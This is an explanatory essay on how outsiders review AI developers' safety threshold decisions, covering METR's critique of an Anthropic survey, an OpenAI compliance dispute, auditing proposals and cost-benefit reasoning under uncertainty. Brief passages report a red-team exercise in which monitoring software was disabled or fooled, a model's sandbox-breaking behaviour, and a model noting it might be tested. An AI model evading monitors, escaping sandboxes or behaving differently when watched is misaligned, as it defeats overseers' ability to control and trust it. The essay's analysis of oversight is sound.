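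One serious problem was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45 percent had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million. If the island clinic asked 16 mechanics how likely its drones were to fail tomorrow, and all of them answered "less than 50 percent", it would learn almost nothing about whether the drones could meet a 98 percent requirement. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in any percentage.

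The survey's wording also encouraged a reassuring answer. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and the survey's title named the safety level at stake. METR considered this a minor issue.

METR took the same view of Anthropic's decision to follow up only with people whose answers implied more risk. It had seen only summaries, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these people hard. Even without pressure, one-sided checking can bias a survey. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answered "likely" and three "unlikely". Contacting only those who answered "likely" would correct the mistakes that overstated the model's ability and leave the ones that understated it.

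The sample was small too. If one in ten of the relevant staff believed the model met the threshold, a random group of 16 would include none of them about 19 percent of the time (0.9^16).

A larger sample would not help much if people can't judge the matter, and METR had reason to doubt that they can. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but their tasks had taken 19 percent longer with the tools. Anthropic's staff had the harder job of guessing what a new model might do with tools that nobody had built yet.

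Another objection would have applied even to a perfect survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early indicator for the automation of other dangerous fields without explaining why AI research would be automated first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted to see the argument.

Anthropic had also asked about full automation, but research could become dangerously fast well before that. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, one to decide what to try and nine to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. If AI cuts the nine weeks to one, the project takes two weeks and research moves five times as fast, although people still make every important decision. METR gave a similar example, in which AI carries out all the research and humans only choose its direction.

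METR also found a reporting error. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the main question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible claim that it had automated a field of research. Much of this evidence appeared only after the release. METR (2026) wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. Anthropic therefore appears to have been right about Opus 4.6, but it released the model before it had good evidence for its conclusion. A developer deciding whether to release its next model won't have months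 of that model's public use to rely on.

### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March, a draft review in mid-April and two finished versions on 27 April. The first version covered the report as it stood. The second assumed that Anthropic would, as METR expected, acknowledge the missing answer and add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. These corrections would make the description of the survey accurate without making the survey better evidence.

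A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information from METR's review, and because the two organisations were still trying out the process, Anthropic could also veto publication altogether. It removed nothing and let both versions appear. Even an unused veto is a problem, because readers see only the reviews that a company has allowed and can't tell whether there were others. The agreement weakened the veto by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared.

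METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only. In its July policy, Anthropic promises roughly this for formal reviews. Reviewers may not reveal confidential information, but they can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. They also cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there.

The evidence has improved in some ways since February. METR tested Claude Mythos 5, a later and stronger model, and Anthropic reported that the results fit its view that the model remained well below its human engineers. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was scoring models on how well they could substitute for its researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent. Unlike a box marked "less than 50 percent," these scores can show change from one model to the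 next, but someone still has to decide what score would meet the threshold.

METR has also obtained better terms. In March, METR (2026) had already reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, with access to the unredacted text. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When it announced the report, METR explained that the companies could approve which private facts it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI, more than twenty times as many people as Anthropic had asked about Opus 4.6.

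Better access has not ended the disagreement over automated research. One way to meet Anthropic's research threshold is to double the pace of AI progress. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A few days later, Mowshowitz cited this estimate in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* when he disputed Anthropic's decision that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold.

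Anthropic could still be right, because METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model and faster research does not necessarily bring equally fast progress. But a range that includes 2 is a poor basis for confidence that the company is below 2. Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met the threshold relied on forecasts, so it doesn't strictly contradict the decision on Mythos 5.2. An outsider could still reasonably ask whether the statement or the decision should determine the company's safeguards.

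### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, within an hour of the release of Opus 4.6. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released such a model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that such a release could be illegal under California's Senate Bill 53, which since January has also forbidden large developers to make misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

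OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI's tests had found no such autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using substitute tests until it had a better method.

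Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing long tasks without help.

Part of this dispute is about whether the criterion for the safeguards had one condition or two. Testing the model could not answer that, but OpenAI could have avoided the question by adding a sentence to its framework a week earlier. The law lets companies change their frameworks, which is why Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law set a very low floor.

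The rest of the dispute is about the burden of proof. For cyber ability, OpenAI put the burden on itself and treated the model as High because it could not show otherwise. For autonomy, it accepted a negative result from tests that it admitted were imperfect. If OpenAI had applied the cyber rule to autonomy too, it would probably have had to add the safeguards. There may be good reasons to treat the two abilities differently, but a company should state them in its framework before anyone knows which rule will suit it.

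The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation, so it was still unclear whether a court would accept OpenAI's reading. The case also shows how such a law could discourage caution. OpenAI exposed itself to the accusation by declaring the model High without proof. If it had waited, its framework would not have required the disputed safeguards, and the watchdog would have had much less to complain about.

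### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The decision also affected Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones.

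Anthropic had expressed doubts about the same decision for earlier models. It called the Mythos 5 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it said it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic's decision that its models did not meet the threshold relied on the May wording, which requires a model to "functionally substitute" for rare experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that, according to the August Risk Report, the models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic had a good reason to replace the looser earlier wording, but the change also spared the company from having to declare that its models had met the threshold.

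Mowshowitz accepted the new wording as a reasonable description of the main danger but worried that it ignored other routes to a weapon. He expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find some other way around it, whenever a model technically crosses it and seems harmless. He thinks they should have to meet a much higher standard before loosening a rule that is about to apply to them.

For Mythos 5.2, the evidence included an exercise in which specialists had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another involved rare-earth elements. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage task and 14 of 16 in the rare-earth task said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for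 work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

The results also showed serious weaknesses. No report from this or any earlier exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant, and it overestimated how original its ideas were. A critic could emphasise the time saved, which had nearly doubled from one model to the other, and Anthropic could emphasise the feasibility scores.

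Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model was below the threshold, but he wanted to know what result would have put it above. He also doubted that such exercises would warn of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic could address the first point by announcing, before the next exercise, what feasibility score would count as crossing the threshold. It could do this even if its tests keep changing, because it could set the score a week before the exercise.

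Outside organisations tested the model before its release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names AISI, METR and Frontier Design, but in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model itself, not biological weapons. It also reports that the model said more often than any other recent Claude model that it might be in a test, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

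### Who else could check

METR could criticize the decision on Opus 4.6 but could not delay the release, which happened a month before METR's review began. Several proposals would give outsiders more access or more power.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, much as accountants check a company's finances. It grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

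| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice, recommended for all leading developers |
| 2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
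| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of Opus 4.6 probably belongs near the first level, because METR had to rely on Anthropic's summaries of its conversations with the five employees. An auditor at the second level might have read the messages or interviewed the employees.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they examine, which is difficult if those companies choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that a developer couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer, and a public body would supervise the auditors. The paper calls for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies. Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI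 or might carry out such audits, including METR, so they have a stake in the proposal.

Secrecy is easier to manage, because auditors can read sensitive material on the company's premises and publish a summary. METR states in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. This gives readers an outsider's assurance that the withheld material wouldn't change those conclusions.

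Speed is a bigger difficulty. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 decision on 8 May, nine weeks after starting it. By then, Anthropic had released a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users, and the review did not apply to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, and that automated monitoring cover the time between audits.

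An easier improvement would be to review the method before the company uses it. METR objected to the choice of answers and the leading wording in a questionnaire that a reviewer could have read in an afternoon, before anyone at Anthropic filled it in. The reviewer could also have asked Anthropic to follow up with people who gave either answer.

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, and they can use secret information about weapons and attackers that private auditors may not see. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary arrangement that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model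 Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A government can act much faster than an auditor and can make a company comply, but it has its own political interests. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. If the government keeps its tests and criteria secret, outsiders can't judge its decisions any better than they can judge a company's.

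Evaluators can also work inside the companies, where they can watch a decision develop instead of waiting for a finished report. METR tried this briefly when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI model (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat. An outsider with only a written description of the software could hardly have established either point.

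In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and for evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may start to share their assumptions. To reduce this risk, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can be stationed at any one American power plant.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, allow the government to block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force.

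Three legislative proposals differ in who has to act first. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so the developer would lose a dispute if the evidence was inconclusive. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which would make it harder for a regulator to show that a company had fallen short. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview two months apart, and at that pace it would release about nine more models before the evaluators arrived.

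Outside evaluators also depend on employees who know where the evidence is weak. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts.

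Whichever account is right, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say less. A developer and an evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing which employees the evaluator may question, what they may discuss and who settles doubtful cases. Employees who followed those rules could then answer questions without fearing that the company would treat their answers as leaks.

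## Acting before the dispute is settled

Outside reviewers of an AI model often finish after the developer has released it, so someone has to decide while estimates of the probability of harm still differ. A short calculation shows when people who disagree about that probability can still agree on what to do.

### When different estimates call for the same action

Suppose a long storm could ground both of the clinic's drones for a week this winter. Keeping a boat on standby all season would cost the clinic $10,000. If the storm came and there was no boat, the clinic would have to fly its patients out by helicopter, which would cost $200,000. Weber puts the chance of such a storm at 10 percent, and Ortiz puts it at 60 percent.

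Call the cost of the precaution *C*, the loss it averts *L*, and the probability of that loss *p*. With the boat, the clinic pays *C* whatever happens. Without it, the clinic loses an average of *p* × *L*. The boat is therefore worth hiring when

*p* > *C* / *L*

Here the line is $10,000 / $200,000, or 5 percent. Both estimates are above it, so Weber and Ortiz should both want the boat and can hire it without settling their argument about the weather. If Weber's estimate were 2 percent, he would expect to lose only $4,000 without the boat and could reasonably refuse to pay $10,000 for it.

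The break-even line depends on the other inputs. If the boat could sail in only four storms out of five, it would avert an average loss of $160,000, and the line would rise to 6.25 percent.

### When further study is worth its price

A study has value only if some result would change what the clinic does. Suppose a weather service sells a seasonal forecast that warns of 90 percent of such storms but gives a false warning before 20 percent of ordinary winters.

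If the chance of a storm is 10 percent, the clinic will get a warning 27 percent of the time. Hiring the boat only after a warning costs an average of $2,700. The forecast misses one storm in ten, which adds an average loss of $2,000. The total is $4,700, compared with $10,000 for always hiring the boat, so the forecast is worth up to $5,300.

| Estimate before the forecast | After a warning | After no warning | Most the forecast is worth |
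|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 0.3% | $1,460 |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | $5,300 |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | Nothing |

Ortiz and Weber agree about hiring the boat but disagree about whether the clinic should buy a forecast first. Ortiz, whose estimate is 60 percent, would hire the boat even after a reassuring forecast, so by her figures buying one would waste the clinic's money. Weber, whose estimate is 10 percent, would buy the forecast first if it cost $3,000.

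If Weber starts at 2 percent, they disagree about the boat as well. A warning would move him to 8 percent and end the dispute, but without one they would remain on opposite sides of the line.

Waiting for a result can also be harmful, for example if somebody else hires the only boat. When the clinic can hire the boat by the month, it can take the precaution while it studies the weather.

### Where the rule fails

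The rule needs a figure for the loss, and people may disagree about that more than about the probability. If the loss could be anything from $50,000 to $1 million, the probability needed to justify acting could be anywhere from 20 percent down to 1 percent. Nobody has a tested figure for the harm from a biological weapon made with AI. Someone who imagines a large enough loss can justify any precaution at any probability, so it also matters whether the precaution itself could cause a large loss, perhaps by slowing work on a vaccine.

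The rule also compares acting now with never acting, which is a mistake when one of the choices is irreversible. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and thinks there is a 4 percent chance that this will cause a loss of 20. Keeping the weights private would mean a loss of 1, so the threshold is 5 percent and the rule favours publication. But suppose a month's testing would show whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would mean a loss of 0.1. Publishing now has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. Waiting has an expected loss of 0.14, which is 0.1 for the delay plus a 4 percent chance of losing 1 because the model proves dangerous and the weights stay private. The developer should wait, because it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. If it offered the model only through its own servers, it could release now and withdraw access later, although it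 couldn't undo harm already done.

The rule counts all costs and losses, regardless of who bears them. Suppose safeguards cost an AI company 1 and avert a loss of 20, of which the company would bear only a tenth. Safeguards are worthwhile for society if the probability of the loss is above 5 percent (1/20), but for the company only if it is above 50 percent (1/2). Two executives with estimates of 10 and 60 percent would therefore agree on safeguards if they counted the whole loss, but disagree if they counted only the company's share. Making the company liable for the whole loss would bring its threshold back to 5 percent, provided it could afford to pay.

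### Setting the burden of proof in advance

The same calculation helps to decide who should have to prove their case. When the burden of a precaution is small compared with the loss, its opponents should have to show that the probability of harm is too low to justify it. When the burden is nearly as large as the loss, its supporters should have to show that the harm is likely.

Before the evidence arrives, everyone should agree on a date for acting, what evidence would change the plan and what happens by default. Ziosi and colleagues explain that risk management standards already call for organisations to decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse it. The clinic could write: "We will hire the boat on 1 October unless the harbour records show that such storms come in fewer than one winter in 20."

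The rule leaves out how strong the evidence has to be. To be 95 percent confident from the records alone, Weber would need 59 winters in a row without a long storm. If the harbour has only 30 years of records, he can't meet that standard even if he is right, so using it decides the question against him in advance. Ortiz might think that is fair for a $10,000 boat, but the clinic should understand this consequence before choosing the standard.

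### Nitze's test for missile defence

The arms control adviser Paul Nitze put the burden of proof on the supporters of missile defence in a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, titled "On the Road to a More Stable Peace" in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He required a defence to be cheaper to extend than to overcome. It also had to be able to survive an attack, because a vulnerable one would tempt the Soviet Union to strike it first.

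Critics of the programme welcomed the test because they expected it to give an almost mathematical answer. But within two months officials began to loosen it, changing "survivable" to "reasonably survivable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Standards for ‘Star Wars’ Modified* (1985). Nitze himself explained that the system as a whole had to survive, even if it lost a radar or a satellite. This clarification was sensible because no weapon is indestructible.

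The change to the cost test was more serious. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, said a defence should not fail the test even if it cost twice as much as the offence. An unnamed State Department official argued that the United States was richer and could afford to pay more. Suppose an extra warhead costs $10 million and stopping it costs $20 million. A rich country might pay that for years, but the Soviet Union would still have a reason to keep adding warheads, which Nitze wanted to prevent. Nitze rejected the State Department official's view but denied that Iklé had contradicted him.

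The two sides also disagreed about the relative costs of defence and offence. A Pentagon official thought that within a decade defence might cost half as much as offence. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* quotes a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the defence. These ratios differ by a factor of at least 100. Nitze had said which costs to compare but not who would estimate them.

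The test lasted because it became law. *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (Hildreth, 1987) describes how the administration confirmed the criteria as policy in June 1985 and Congress then adopted them. The president could not deploy any part of the system without certifying that it met both criteria. Congress counted the cost of Soviet countermeasures as well as extra missiles. According to notes in the U.S. Code (2001), under the law of November 1985, deployment could be funded only if Congress approved the money in new legislation after the certification. An optimistic president therefore could not have started deployment alone.

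Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the programme's director, James Abrahamson, later wanted to replace the cost test with "affordability", which included things nobody could measure. By 1988 the programme was planning to deploy a limited first phase in the 1990s and more advanced weapons later. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found that the first phase's cost, effectiveness and survivability were still very uncertain. The first phase might stop anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them. Committing to it early made sense only for someone who expected engineers to solve the later problems, would accept a defence that weakened as Soviet missiles improved, or thought the Soviet Union would agree to cut its forces.

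Outsiders couldn't fully check the survivability test because the Pentagon would not allow publication of three chapters on countermeasures and attacks on the system. No president had deployed the system by the time Congress repealed the requirement in February 1996. Nitze's test was probably only part of the reason, since the technology was not ready and the Soviet Union had collapsed.

### Safeguards without a finding

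AI developers have several times applied the safeguards for a threshold without showing that a model had crossed it. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy then required stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, if a model reached the lower of its weapons thresholds, which concerns help for people with only basic technical training. The policy also required them if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold, which put the burden of proof on the company.

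Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the protections, and said that deciding this takes longer as models approach a threshold. Even before these results, the company had decided to protect its next leading model early, because it wanted the safeguards ready before they were required and expected to need practice in running them.

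OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and several small improvements could together push a model past it.

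The test results were mixed. On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, the agent got four right, while the earlier o3 averaged 1.5. On a set of virology problems, it did no better than earlier models. Experts who tried it thought its mistakes could set back a moderately experienced person by months. If the line was 5 percent, these results were probably enough to act on, but they were not enough to prove that the model had crossed the threshold. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

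OpenAI gave the same reason when it applied the biological safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without proof that the model had reached that level, which led to the dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. In August it applied the same approach to its top level, Critical.

| Model | Threshold | What the developer knew when it acted | Later finding |
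|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help with biological and similar weapons | Could not rule it out | Anthropic still called the biological evidence on its models ambiguous in February 2026 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High, biology | No definitive evidence | None announced at release |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | None announced at release |
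| Astra, August 2026 | Critical, cybersecurity | Could not rule it out | Crossed, announced 25 days later |

The early action turned out to be justified for Astra. In later tests, experts watched the model find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and use them to run commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

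Acting early helps only if the safeguards work. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the ChatGPT agent decision a significant step. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary, pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it had the security controls its framework required for a High model, and that outsiders could hardly check such a claim.

### Objections to acting by default

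One objection is that a threshold becomes uninformative if developers act as though every new model has crossed it. Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever it puts the probability of danger above 5 percent. Outsiders who know only that it added them can't tell whether its estimate was 6 percent or 90 percent. A government considering a restriction that costs half as much as the loss it would avert needs to know whether the probability of that loss is above 50 percent.

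Anthropic conceded much of this in February 2026. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty weakened its case. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low or that it was high. Stronger models were available before the longer studies ended.

The information was missing because of limitations in the tests, though, and delaying the safeguards would not have improved the tests. Anthropic also kept the ordinary protections for Claude Sonnet 4, which was released with Opus 4 but was well short of the threshold. A developer can preserve more information by publishing its estimate of the probability that a model has crossed the threshold along with its decision, and by using different labels for "crossed" and "not ruled out". In a forum discussion of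 *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader was unsure how those two differed for Opus 4, although Anthropic had said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

More troubling, a company may stop looking for the answer once the safeguards are in place. It has already paid for them, and a finding that the model is dangerous would bring bad publicity.

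Safeguards also inconvenience legitimate users. Suppose people have ten million conversations about biology with a model, and 100 of them involve someone trying to make a weapon. A filter that stops 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest will block 95 dangerous conversations and about 50,000 harmless ones. If each mistake wastes $10 of somebody's time, the mistakes cost $500,000 in total. The filter is worth that if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster. Biologists who lose an afternoon might still object that they weren't consulted.

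Anthropic tried to limit this burden by aiming its filters at long, detailed help with biological weapons rather than at single facts anyone can look up. It also exempts some vetted organisations from certain filters, but it offers this to organisations it has an established relationship with, so a large laboratory will probably get an exemption more easily than a student. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

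The strongest objection is that a company may be unable to provide the protections required at the highest thresholds alone. Anthropic found it could afford the Level 3 protections on its own, but thought those for higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

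An affordable safeguard can still be pointless if only one company adopts it. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, an attacker needs only one of them, and protecting each model costs 6. Together the companies would spend 12 to avert a loss of 20, which is worthwhile if the loss is more than 60 percent likely. One company alone would spend 6 and avert almost nothing, because the attacker would use the other model.

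Astra is a partial answer, since OpenAI took precautions at its top level before it had proof. These included a temporary pause on some work, which a single company can manage for a few weeks. Pausing until the company could keep out the best state hackers would be much harder while competitors kept releasing models.

### Staged release and review triggers

A developer can use a *staged release*, giving a model or its riskiest abilities to a small group first and widening access as evidence comes in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's general release on 3 September. But for advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then add vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

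A staged release reduces the possible loss while the developer learns. If releasing to the first group carries only 2 percent of the danger of a full release, a loss of 20 becomes 0.4, so a safeguard that costs 1 is not yet worth adding. Meanwhile, the developer can find out whether it will need that safeguard later.

The absence of serious incidents in the first stage of a staged release is weak evidence about rare harms. If 1,000 users cause no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Ten million users at that rate would cause 30,000 incidents. Vetted users are also less likely to misuse a model than the public, so their good behaviour is a poor guide to what criminals would do. A staged release is more useful for learning what a model can do and how often its filters block legitimate work.

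Developers and their critics can also agree on a *review trigger*, a date or event that reopens the decision. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the extra protections from Opus 4 if it concluded the model was below the threshold, but it set no deadline and did not specify what evidence would be enough. With a trigger, both sides would know when the company had to decide again and what would happen if the evidence was still unclear.

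For biological safeguards, the trigger could be the result of a new laboratory trial with novices. Suppose both sides agree beforehand that a model gives significant help if it makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If the trial's whole range of plausible values is below 1.5, the developer relaxes its filters. If the whole range is above 1.5, it declares the threshold crossed. If the range includes 1.5, the safeguards stay for another six months and the developer pays for a larger trial.

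The 2025 trial's range of 0.74 to 2.6 would have led to the larger trial. A developer that had to pay for that trial would have a reason to keep looking for the answer after the safeguards were in place.
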